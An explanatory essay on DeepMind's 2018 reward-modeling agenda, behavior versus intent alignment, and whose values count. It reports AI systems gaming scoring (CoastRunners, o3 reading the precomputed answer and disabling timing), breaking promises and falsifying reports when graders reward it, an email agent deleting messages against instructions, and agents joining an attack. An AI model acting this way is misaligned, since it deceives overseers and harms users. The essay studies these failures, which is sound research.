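# User intention as the alignment target in DeepMind's 2018 reward-modeling agenda

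## What the 2018 paper proposed

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) is a research agenda by Jan Leike, David Krueger, Tom Everitt, Miljan Martic, Vishal Maini and Shane Legg, then all at the AI company DeepMind. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 19 November 2018, and Vika (2018) announced it a day later on the discussion forum LessWrong, in *New safety research agenda*. It addresses what Leike and his colleagues called the agent alignment problem: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with ..." They proposed to approach it by having a machine use a person's feedback to learn what that person wants done.

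In reinforcement learning, an agent is a computer program that acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it takes an action, such as a keystroke or the movement of a motor, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. Its policy is the rule that gives a probability distribution over its next action, based on its past actions and observations. A reward function scores the agent's behavior at every step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Later rewards often count slightly less than earlier ones, so that the agent maximizes a sum such as $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. What people want can influence this procedure only through the rewards.

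A reward function does not always capture what the user intends. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported an experiment with the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal of the game as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal well enough, and they trained an agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, yet scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The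 agent had successfully learned to earn reward, so the fault lay in the reward function.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the people who set up the scoring did not intend. Odd behavior alone is not enough to identify it. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in one game was one that no human would have recommended, and it turned the game. Leike compared this move with the boat race in a Future of Life Institute interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). Both machines did something that a person would not have done, but he explained the difference by the goal of each task. AlphaGo's move served the goal of winning, while the boat's behavior did not serve the goal of getting around the track. Getting useful surprises without unwanted ones therefore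 requires some understanding of what the person wanted, which is how intentions came into the 2018 question.

Better learning algorithms do not fix a misspecified reward and may make the problem worse. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside. It flipped the red block over. They argue that a very good algorithm finds the loophole in a slightly wrong reward, while a poor one may never find it and so end up closer to what the designer meant.

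In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a small text-grid version of the boat race, in which arrow tiles on a circuit give reward. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile and back off it, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The prompts did not mention laps, so GPT-5-mini may have looped because it did not know the task. To check whether ignorance could explain such behavior, Çağatan and Zhao told a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its objective was to complete laps. Its score on a hidden measure of real progress rose from about −9 to 22, compared with 48 for the Thinking model, which had no such hint. Ignorance of the task therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap between those two models. Çağatan and Zhao did not run the same check on GPT-5-mini.

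### Learning the reward from a person

Unlike games, tasks such as ordering food, answering emails and running a business don't come with a score. For such tasks, Leike and colleagues proposed learning the reward function instead of writing it by hand, an approach they called reward modeling. Feedback from a person trains a reward model, which is a learned reward function, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to score well on that model. The reward model represents what the agent should achieve (they called this the "What?"), and the policy represents how to achieve it (the "How?").

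The agent, the user and the reward model work in a loop. The agent acts in its environment and receives observations, and the user gives feedback on stretches of its behavior. The reward model learns from this feedback to estimate how well behavior fits what the user has in mind, and it supplies the agent with rewards. The agent adjusts its policy to get more reward, which produces new behavior for the user to evaluate. The user is a single person who has the task in mind, gives the feedback and receives the result. Leike and colleagues set aside whose preferences should count and some related questions, which they grouped under the name "preference payload". They also left the form of the feedback open; it could be demonstrations, scores, or choices between two pieces of behavior.

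*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) had already described a version of the loop, tested in experiments by DeepMind and OpenAI. A person with no technical background saw pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that showed more progress toward the goal. The choices trained a reward predictor, which then trained the agent. About 900 pieces of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which the simulator did not score. In the driving game Enduro, the same method taught an agent to drive alongside another car, although the game rewards overtaking. The person had to review only around 0.1 percent of the agent's behavior. The method did not work at all on the games Qbert and Breakout.

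How does a pile of choices become a reward? The usual device is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics that turns two scores into the chance that one option beats the other. If the reward model $r$ gives behaviors $A$ and $B$ the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the predicted probability that the person picks $A$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

Equal scores give each clip a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring clip about a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same method in the training of language models, where people compare two answers to a prompt instead of two clips. The language model is then trained to maximize the learned score minus a penalty for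 drifting too far from its starting version. With modifications, this 2018 research direction is now central to how companies shape their chatbots.

Leike and colleagues saw several advantages in keeping the reward model separate from the policy. The user does not have to give feedback on everything the agent does, which matters because an agent may need weeks of playing time to learn a single Atari game. Engineers can swap in a more capable agent without starting over. They can also check separately whether the reward model has captured the user's intentions and whether the policy earns high reward under that model. A policy can perform poorly even when the reward model is right, for instance because the agent never explored enough to find the behavior that earns high reward. The user can also judge an outcome without working out which of a thousand earlier actions caused it, because the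 agent handles this credit assignment problem.

A learned reward can have loopholes of its own. In the Atari game Hero, the player earns points for shooting spiders. Leike described in the Future of Life Institute interview how an agent learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting and then turn around, so that the shot went the other way. The reward model gave a reward as though the shot were about to hit, but the spider survived, so the agent could repeat the trick indefinitely. A person who keeps giving feedback during training can notice this and correct the reward model, which is why the user stays in the loop. Such corrections may not keep up in practice, which Leike and colleagues call one of the biggest open questions about their approach and possibly its greatest weakness.

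Leike and colleagues gave a short argument that a suitable reward function exists. Let $H$ be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as it should. If $H$ is not empty, consider the reward function that gives a reward every few steps if and only if the history so far belongs to $H$. An agent that maximizes this reward perfectly will produce behavior from $H$ with probability 1. The argument is sound but establishes little, because it assumes a way of telling which histories belong to $H$, and that is hard to find. They noted that it remains to be shown that a reward model can represent such a function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalize correctly, and that the trained agent ends up close enough to $H$.

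### The two assumptions

The research direction rests on two assumptions. The first is that "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." Leike and colleagues base this partly on the observation that most people manage to learn what others intend, and partly on machine learning's record with fuzzy concepts. Nobody can write down a formula for what visually distinguishes a cat from a dog, yet a program with enough labeled pictures learns to tell them apart. Perhaps a program with enough feedback can learn a user's intentions in the same way, including those that can't be stated precisely. The analogy leaves a good deal to test, since people who label a picture of a cat can see what they are labeling and mostly agree on the answer. The section "Whether feedback can reveal an intention" covers the evidence.

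The second assumption is that, for many tasks people want solved, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." For example, someone who could never do a backflip can watch a clip and tell whether the robot did one. "Easier" may mean less labor, fewer insights, or something closer to the formal notion of difficulty in computer science, where checking a proposed solution can be far quicker than finding one. Given a map of roads between towns, the known methods of finding a round trip that visits each town exactly once can take a time that grows exponentially with the number of towns, while checking a proposed trip takes hardly any time. Leike and colleagues conceded that the assumption fails for some tasks. For a person who does not know the answer to a question, a bare yes or no is as hard to judge as to produce. They thought that asking for an explanation along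 with the answer would restore the advantage, because explanations are typically easier to assess than to produce.

If the second assumption holds, a person can train an agent to do things the person cannot do. The person may still need help judging harder tasks, so Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained earlier help the user evaluate the next, more capable agent. Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every judgment would be slow and expensive, so the user first trains assistants, again by reward modeling, on narrower jobs. One summarizes the plot, another checks spelling and grammar, and others report on character development or the flow of the prose. Each job is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could judge whether an assistant has done it well. The user rates the novel with the help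 of these reports, and those ratings train the novel-writing agent, which might later assist with something harder. The evaluation must cover every aspect of the work, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. It was also unknown whether small mistakes by the assistants would grow from one level to the next. At the end of 2019 Leike told the Future of Life Institute that the recursive part was "only in the idea stage", and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of methods for supervising AI agents, still finds it premature to rank the technique against its rivals for agents in real use.

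Leike and colleagues presented their agenda as a list of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling can achieve alignment, not as a plan that would achieve it if carried out.

### An inbox to clear by Monday

Leike and colleagues hoped agents would take over simple tasks such as answering emails, and noted in passing that "there are emails that a personal assistant should never write". One such assistant now is OpenClaw, an agent that works through its user's own accounts and whose website lists clearing the inbox first among its services. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, connected it to her mail and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages rapidly. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes her account of running to her computer to stop it.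 She had earlier tried the agent on a small test mailbox, where it followed the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her explanation that, with her real mailbox, the agent lost the instruction during compaction, a step that condenses earlier text to make room for more.

The following sections use a milder case, in which the agent forgets nothing. On a Friday afternoon, a user with several hundred unread messages tells an agent, "Clear the inbox by Monday." Taken literally, the instruction is to empty the inbox by a deadline, and an agent could do that within a minute by deleting everything. The user intends to start the week with no email left to deal with, roughly by answering the quick messages, filing the receipts and handling the rest somehow. Suppose the agent prepared two results and let the user choose between a completely empty inbox and one with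 five messages left that need a personal reply. The user might well pick the empty one. Yet the user might benefit most from something else, such as replying this weekend to a letter from the doctor's office that they have been avoiding for a month.

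## Whether acting in accordance with an intention concerns behavior or motive

Leike and colleagues defined acting in accordance with a user's intentions by behavior, in a formal setting that does not represent an agent's motives. Seven months earlier, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had defined alignment by motive alone. Suppose one agent answers the quick messages in a user's mailbox and files the receipts because it is trying to help the user, while another does the same work because the user checks it every evening. As long as the checks continue, both agents satisfy the behavioral definition, but only the first satisfies Christiano's.

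### The formal definition

The formal setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it only partly observes. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the actions and observations available to the agent, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule for what the agent observes next. It normally also includes a reward function, but Leike and colleagues left this out because the environment alone does not determine what counts as good behavior.

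By step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_t o_t$ of actions $a$ and observations $o$. Its policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h_t)$ that it takes action $a$ next. The user communicates intentions to the agent through an "interaction protocol", which Leike and colleagues left unspecified to keep the framework flexible. They defined a solution to the agent alignment problem as "a policy producing behavior that is in accordance with the user's intentions".

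No symbol in this setup stands for the intention, which appears only in the English sentence that defines a solution. Two users could have identical mailboxes, but one wants newsletters deleted and the other wants them kept in a folder. The states, actions and rules are the same for both, yet a policy that solves the problem for one user fails for the other. The agent can learn about this difference only through the protocol, which the setup leaves unspecified. *On the expressivity of Markov reward* (2021), a paper about what rewards can encode, distinguishes how a designer, Alice, thinks of a task from how she gives an agent, Bob, an incentive to pursue it. The 2018 setup can represent how Alice expresses the task, but not the task itself.

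The closest thing to a symbol for the intention is $H$, the set of acceptable histories in the argument that a suitable reward function exists. To see why the argument works, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step at which its history belongs to $H$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that a history that has left $H$ never returns to it, as when the agent permanently deletes a message the user needed. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that stays in $H$ forever collects

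$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100.$$

An agent that stays for 50 steps and then deletes the message collects only

$$\frac{1 - 0.99^{50}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 39.5.$$

Leaving later costs less, but it always costs something, so an agent that maximizes this reward stays in $H$ if it can.

Leike and colleagues require only that the set of histories $H$ not be empty. But for the result to hold with probability 1, some policy must also be able to keep the history in $H$ however the environment responds. If $H$ contained only histories in which the mail server never fails, no policy could guarantee this. One can meet the condition by defining $H$ broadly enough that a server failure does not count against an agent that handled it well.

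With that condition added, the argument shows that rewards are expressive enough, since for any such $H$, some reward function makes staying in $H$ the best thing an agent can do. This works partly because the reward can depend on the whole history. A reward that depended only on the mailbox's current contents could not distinguish an agent that asked before deleting a message from one that deleted it without asking.

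The argument still depends on how $H$ is defined. Leike and colleagues describe its members simply as the histories that "correspond to aligned behavior" and avoid a list of known problems, such as harmful side effects. This presupposes that acting in accordance with the user's intentions is a matter of behavior rather than motive, because a history records what the agent did and observed, not what it was aiming at. If the helpful agent and the agent that fears the evening check produce the same history, whether that history belongs in $H$ doesn't depend on which agent produced it.

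### Trying to do what someone wants

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, a notion later called intent alignment. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what an employer wants. The assistant may still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realizing that the employer would mind. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Christiano also thinks that the question of whether an AI is aligned may lose its meaning for very weak systems, such as one that cannot recognize its operator.

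In his example, an AI thinks that its operator likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but the operator prefers oranges. Whether the AI is trying to do what the operator wants depends on an ambiguity that philosophers mark with the Latin terms *de dicto* ("about what is said") and *de re* ("about the thing"). On the *de dicto* reading, it is, because its goal is whatever fits the description "what the operator wants", and it believes that apples fit. On the *de re* reading, the AI would have to be trying to get the particular thing the operator wants, which is oranges, so it is not.

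Christiano adopted the *de dicto* reading, so he counted the AI with the apples as aligned. He considered the *de re* reading defensible too, but liked it less because it would bring in problems such as correcting the AI's errors about psychology and morality. He thought these problems were much less urgent and would probably need quite different techniques.

The *de dicto* reading still has consequences for behavior. An AI that aims at whatever its operator wants has a reason to find out what that is, while an AI whose goal was simply to buy apples would not. Christiano expects the first AI to decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it is already and how annoying the question would be. It may misjudge this too and fail to ask when it should.

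He called his own definition "extremely imprecise" for two reasons. First, it is unclear what it means for an AI system to have an intention or a motive. He warned against equating the motive with the objective the system was optimized for, because evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but humans don't generally aim at it. Second, he found "what the operator wants" even more problematic, and thought nobody could build an aligned AI without making it clearer.

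Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) gave the two ideas separate names in *Alignment of Language Agents*. Everitt had also worked on the 2018 paper. The 2021 paper calls the 2018 question the behavior alignment problem and phrases it as how to create an agent that behaves in accordance with what a human wants. The intent alignment problem, which it credits to Christiano, is how to create an agent that intends to do what a human wants. The intentions in the 2018 question are the user's, while the "intent" in "intent alignment" is the AI's. An AI could therefore be intent-aligned with a person who wants something but has not formed any intention about it.

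Kenton and colleagues describe two ways to split up the behavior alignment problem. The first is to build an agent that intends to do what the human wants, then make it competent at carrying out its intentions. The second is to specify an objective that captures what the human wants, then optimize for it. Reward modeling takes the second approach, with an objective learned from feedback. In principle, this approach could achieve intent alignment if the learned objective amounted to "try to assist the human". Kenton and colleagues doubt that this would work, because a slightly wrong objective produces an agent that does whatever that objective rewards.

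They saw an advantage in starting with the agent's intent. If an agent is trying to help, its remaining failures are mistakes rather than malice, which might rule out the most damaging kind of behavior. But nobody knew how to express mathematically what it means for an AI to try to do something. Asking the AI what it is trying to do would not be enough, because nobody would know whether to trust the answer.

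### Four agents and one inbox

An agent's behavior may or may not accord with the user's intention, whether or not the agent is trying to do what the user wants. The instruction to clear the inbox by Monday illustrates all four combinations.

| | Behavior accords | Behavior does not accord |
|---|---|---|
| **Trying to do what the user wants** | Answers the quick messages, files the receipts and asks about the rest | Deletes the receipts in the mistaken belief that the user has copies |
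| **Not trying to do what the user wants** | Does the same good work, but only because the user checks it every evening | Deletes everything to bring the message count to zero, knowing that the user would object |

The definitions give the same result for the agent that tries and succeeds and for the one that knowingly deletes everything, but different results for the lost receipts and the evening checks.

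The agent that deletes the receipts is aligned in Christiano's sense, but its policy is not a solution in the 2018 sense. The distinction matters for what to do next, though the user may not care about it, since the receipts are gone either way. A definition by motive separates failures that information can fix from failures that it can't. Telling the agent that deletes the receipts that there are no copies would stop it from doing so again. The agent that deletes everything already knew that the user objects, so telling it would achieve nothing.

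Whether the agent that fears the evening check meets the 2018 definition depends on how much behavior the definition covers. A policy assigns actions to histories that may never occur, including one in which the user goes on vacation and stops checking. If accordance has to hold in every situation the agent could face, the agent fails even before the vacation, because its policy already includes what it would do while the user is away. It passes until the user leaves if accordance has to hold only in situations that actually arise. The 2018 wording about "producing behavior" suggests this narrower test. But Leike and colleagues also say that a solution must avoid what they call the absent supervisor problem, in which an agent has an incentive to take shortcuts and cheat when nobody is watching, so they evidently did not want this agent to pass.

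The broader test brings the two definitions much closer together, because it counts a bad motive as a failure whenever that motive would lead to bad behavior in some situation the agent could meet. The definitions would then disagree only about honest mistakes and about an agent that wants something else but would never act on it in any possible situation. It is hard to say what that agent's wanting would consist of. But the broader test is much harder to apply, since nobody can observe what an agent would do in every possible situation.

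In *What is the alignment problem?*, Leike later proposed a definition that takes ability into account. A system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the intended task as well as it could. Under this definition, the agent with the receipts isn't misaligned if it couldn't have known that there were no copies, which is closer to Christiano's view. But the definition still depends on what the system does, so the agent that fears the evening check is aligned as long as it does its best. The definition is also hard to apply, because showing that a system is misaligned requires showing that it could have done better. In Leike's example, a customer service representative doesn't answer a question, and the caller can't tell whether the representative doesn't know the answer or has orders not to give it.

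### Whether the reward function reveals the agent's intentions

The 2018 paper discusses the agent's own intentions in one place. Leike and colleagues say that one advantage of learning the reward function separately is that whoever understands it knows what the agent is optimizing for, and in particular "whether its intentions are aligned with the user's intentions". Engineers could discover an agent's motive this way by inspecting its reward model, without waiting for it to misbehave, but only if the agent is after what the reward function rewards.

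The same paper describes a reason to doubt this, which it calls the "reward-result gap". This is the difference between the reward model that trained the agent and the reward function that the agent *seems* to be optimizing, which perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from an agent's policy to a reward function that the policy would maximize.

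Rewards that are too rare or of the wrong magnitude can cause such a gap, and so can too little exploration. Suppose the inbox agent has a flawless reward model, which gives a high reward for asking the user about doubtful messages. If the agent never asked during training, it never received that reward, and it will keep guessing. Someone observing its behavior would infer that it doesn't mind being wrong, even though its reward model gives a high reward for asking.

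Leike and colleagues add that engineers may have to tailor the reward model to an agent's shortcomings, for example by shaping it to steer the agent away from unsafe states, rather than have it capture only what the user intends. This further weakens the case for inferring intentions from the reward function, because a reward model adjusted this way represents the user's intentions less faithfully, even if it trains an agent that fulfills them better.

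Closing the gap would still not reveal the motive, because many reward functions fit the same behavior. Even a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any policy, since every policy then does equally well. The goals "handle the mail well" and "satisfy the person who checks the mail" also call for the same actions, as long as that person checks carefully.

The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further and denies that trained agents generally pursue reward. On this view, reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. Rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens its tendencies to recognize trash, go toward it and put it away. The agent may end up seeking out trash with no interest in the reward signal. The essay predicts that agents trained by reinforcement learning with large neural networks will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake.

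An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In a well-known example from *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), an agent received a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, because the agent competently pursues the wrong goal. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the reward function would have wrongly concluded that it was trying to collect the coin.

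Training might still produce an agent that pursues reward. A contribution to the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives the hypothetical example of an agent that has learned to change its choice after five failures. This may be a habit, or the network may have learned to estimate the probability that conditions have changed and to switch when switching has the higher expected reward. In the second case, the training algorithm contains no model of the environment, but it has produced an agent that has one and uses it to maximize reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some related motives are at least as plausible as a desire for reward. Experiments are therefore needed to determine what a particular agent pursues.

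### Knowing the intention and acting against it

Current language models can often know that what they are doing is unintended, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which had no concept of a race. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests in which METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's model o3 tasks in software development and AI research. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Instead, o3 wrote code that searched memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a step needed to measure the running time, so it appeared to be almost infinitely fast.

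METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Ignorance of the user's intention is therefore a poor explanation for what o3 did on the graphics task. It still explains part of the behavior, because on some other tasks o3 reliably judged that its hacks matched what users intended. But o3 gave its answers about the graphics task after producing the plan. They show that it could recognize the conflict when asked, but not whether it took the conflict into account while planning.

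On another task, METR added different sentences to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned a hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledged that o3 may have recognized that this story was made up, and that models may treat such tasks as games in which finding loopholes is part of the challenge.

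The behavior was also far from universal. An earlier version of o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs across one large set of tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on a different set, perhaps because the model could read the entire scoring function there. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests. It presumably learned to cheat in training and carried the behavior over, which is as consistent with a reinforced habit as with a desire for high scores.

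Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to test whether a model follows the people it works for or the process that scores it, which they call the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model may hack from habit without representing the grader at all, while a reward-seeking model, like the agent that fears the evening check, may behave impeccably because the grader rewards good behavior.

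As long as the grader rewards what people intend, a reward-seeking model and an intent-aligned model behave identically. The experiment separates them by changing what the model believes. Højmark and colleagues trained the models further on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another source prefers the opposite. They didn't use the simpler method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. The opposing preference came from users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership or, for comparison, a fictional EU law.

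The conflict between the two parties is essential. Suppose that a model learns only that the grader likes single quotation marks in code, and starts using them. It may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. If the documents also state that users prefer double quotation marks, a move to single ones no longer looks like service to the user. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. In one copy, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite, written $\neg f$. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy shows feature $f$, the measure is

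$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means that the model leans toward the grader, and a negative one that it leans toward the other party.

They applied this to four snapshots of o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On neutral coding style choices, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late snapshots. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

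In a further test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its coding task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
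|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot kept its promise far more often when it believed that keeping promises earned reward. The 87 percent was close to its rate before it read the documents, as though it had assumed all along that the grader wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. In one transcript, picked by the researchers as an illustration, the model recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the tests would fail if it was honest, and then made the promise and broke it.

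Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version. The result is still a reason to trust changes between snapshots more than the absolute size of a gap. Two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack provided a more independent check. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the hacking version, compared with 2 for the original.

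The evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the snapshots are not OpenAI's released o3. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the beliefs it targeted. But these snapshots did act on beliefs about reward, which counts against any general claim that trained agents ignore it. This does not refute the narrower prediction in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents will not value reward primarily and for its own sake, because the measure does not distinguish wanting reward for itself from wanting it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

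Models can also openly act on what a grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same research, a late snapshot was asked for a random odd number and answered 4. The request appeared next to a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents joined a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face even though they realized it was outside their task and unethical.

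These findings suggest that the 2018 paper's first assumption, that a machine can learn user intentions accurately enough, could be true of a model that doesn't act on those intentions. In reward modeling, the reward model learns the intentions and the agent receives only the rewards. The agent will do what the user intends for as long as it pursues high scores from an accurate reward model, but an accurate reward model is hard to get ("Whether feedback can reveal an intention"). The tests of o3 mostly used automatic scoring of code, not a reward model trained by a user. But METR expects similar behavior in any kind of reinforcement learning, because an agent can learn to convince a judge that its answer is good, for example through flattery, instead of doing what the user wants ("How intentions differ from preferences").

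## The single user and the question of whose values count

An agent that always does what its user intends can still harm other people. Leike and colleagues excluded such cases by limiting their question to "aligning a single agent to a single user". They set aside three questions, which they called the preference payload: whose preferences an agent should serve, how to combine and trade off different users' preferences, and when an agent should disobey ("How intentions differ from instructions"). The name suggests that researchers can develop a method for aligning agents without answering these questions.

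"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" grants that questions about whose values count are obviously important, but claims that its method does not depend on the answers. It says reward modeling can work with any ethical theory, user preferences, or legal or social framework, provided that people can supply enough feedback. Some values might take more feedback to teach than others.

The 2018 agenda does not require an agent to learn all of its single user's values. The user only has to be able to communicate intentions "for the task at hand". An agent that clears an inbox has to learn what this user wants done with receipts and newsletters, but it can ignore the user's views on inheritance tax. The restriction to one person was common at the time. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, observed that most technical discussion of alignment concerned one person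 and one agent.

Leike and colleagues did not spell out why researchers could leave the payload for later, but their remarks suggest an argument:

1. Researchers can state the technical problem for one agent and one user.
2. A method that solves this problem will work whatever the user wants.
3. People can therefore decide separately, and later, whose values AI systems should serve.

### One user and everyone else

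Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effects on others. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They read Christiano's definition as mainly about direct alignment, because the operator could want something that greatly harms others. The question posed in the 2018 agenda is also mainly about direct alignment.

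In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network. It succeeds, but it also increases political polarization. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on regardless, the system is doing what he wants, but social alignment has failed. Under a definition of alignment that refers only to Mark's intentions, the second case is a success, even though the public is just as polarized as in the first.

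Managing a user's email also affects other people. Suppose the inbox agent clears forty messages by forwarding them to a colleague, who spends Sunday answering them. If the user intended this, the agent has behaved as the 2018 definition requires. The colleague bears what economists call an externality, in this case a burden they did not agree to and are not compensated for. Under the definition, that burden counts only if the user takes it into account.

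Korinek and Balwit point out that if the operator were a perfect altruist, who weighed everyone else's welfare equally with their own, aligning an AI system with the operator (direct alignment) would also align it with society (social alignment). But an altruist can be wrong about what other people want, and one whose AI system acts on that mistake becomes a dictator by imposing it on them.

Researchers can still state the problem for one user, and a solution would be useful, but extending it to many people is harder. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common approach, which is to have the AI satisfy everyone's combined preferences. This treats the group as one large user, but a group may have no consistent ranking for an agent to learn. For example, three people who share an inbox may disagree about what to do with old newsletters.

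| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Keep | File | Delete |
| **Ben** | File | Delete | Keep |
| **Chloe** | Delete | Keep | File |

Two of the three prefer keeping the newsletters to filing them, two prefer filing to deleting them, and two prefer deleting to keeping them. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. A reward model trained on everyone's pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry formula would give all three options the same score, because each wins as often as it loses. The model would then predict an even chance for choices that actually split two to one. More feedback from the same people would not help, because their preferences are already clear.

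The problem extends beyond majority voting. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under a few plausible conditions, the only rule that always turns individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking is to let one person decide. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for partial agreement. They consider a system socially aligned if its choices never contradict the part of the ranking on which society generally agrees. For example, people may agree that option A is better than B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. Rights are a familiar way to record such agreement, since they protect certain things and leave many other choices open.

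A reward function cannot leave a comparison open in this way, because it gives every option a number, so B must score higher than C, lower, or the same. If nobody chooses the ranking, it will depend on accidents of the training data. The three people could avoid this by appointing a committee to give all the feedback. Reward modeling would then work as before, with the committee as the user, but only because the committee had already combined everyone's preferences, which is one of the tasks that Leike and colleagues set aside.

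### Whether the method suits every kind of value

Iason Gabriel, a DeepMind philosopher who had commented on the 2018 paper, challenged this kind of agnosticism in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He calls it the "simple thesis", the view that researchers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets people load whatever values they like afterward. He notes that some who hold this view also tacitly assume that the philosophical questions can wait.

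Gabriel doubts the thesis because the way researchers build agents may favor some values over others. A reinforcement learning agent maximizes its total reward over time. Act utilitarianism has the same structure, since it holds that the right action is the one that creates the most happiness overall. He therefore expects such agents to be easier to align with theories that judge actions by their consequences, such as utilitarianism, than with other theories.

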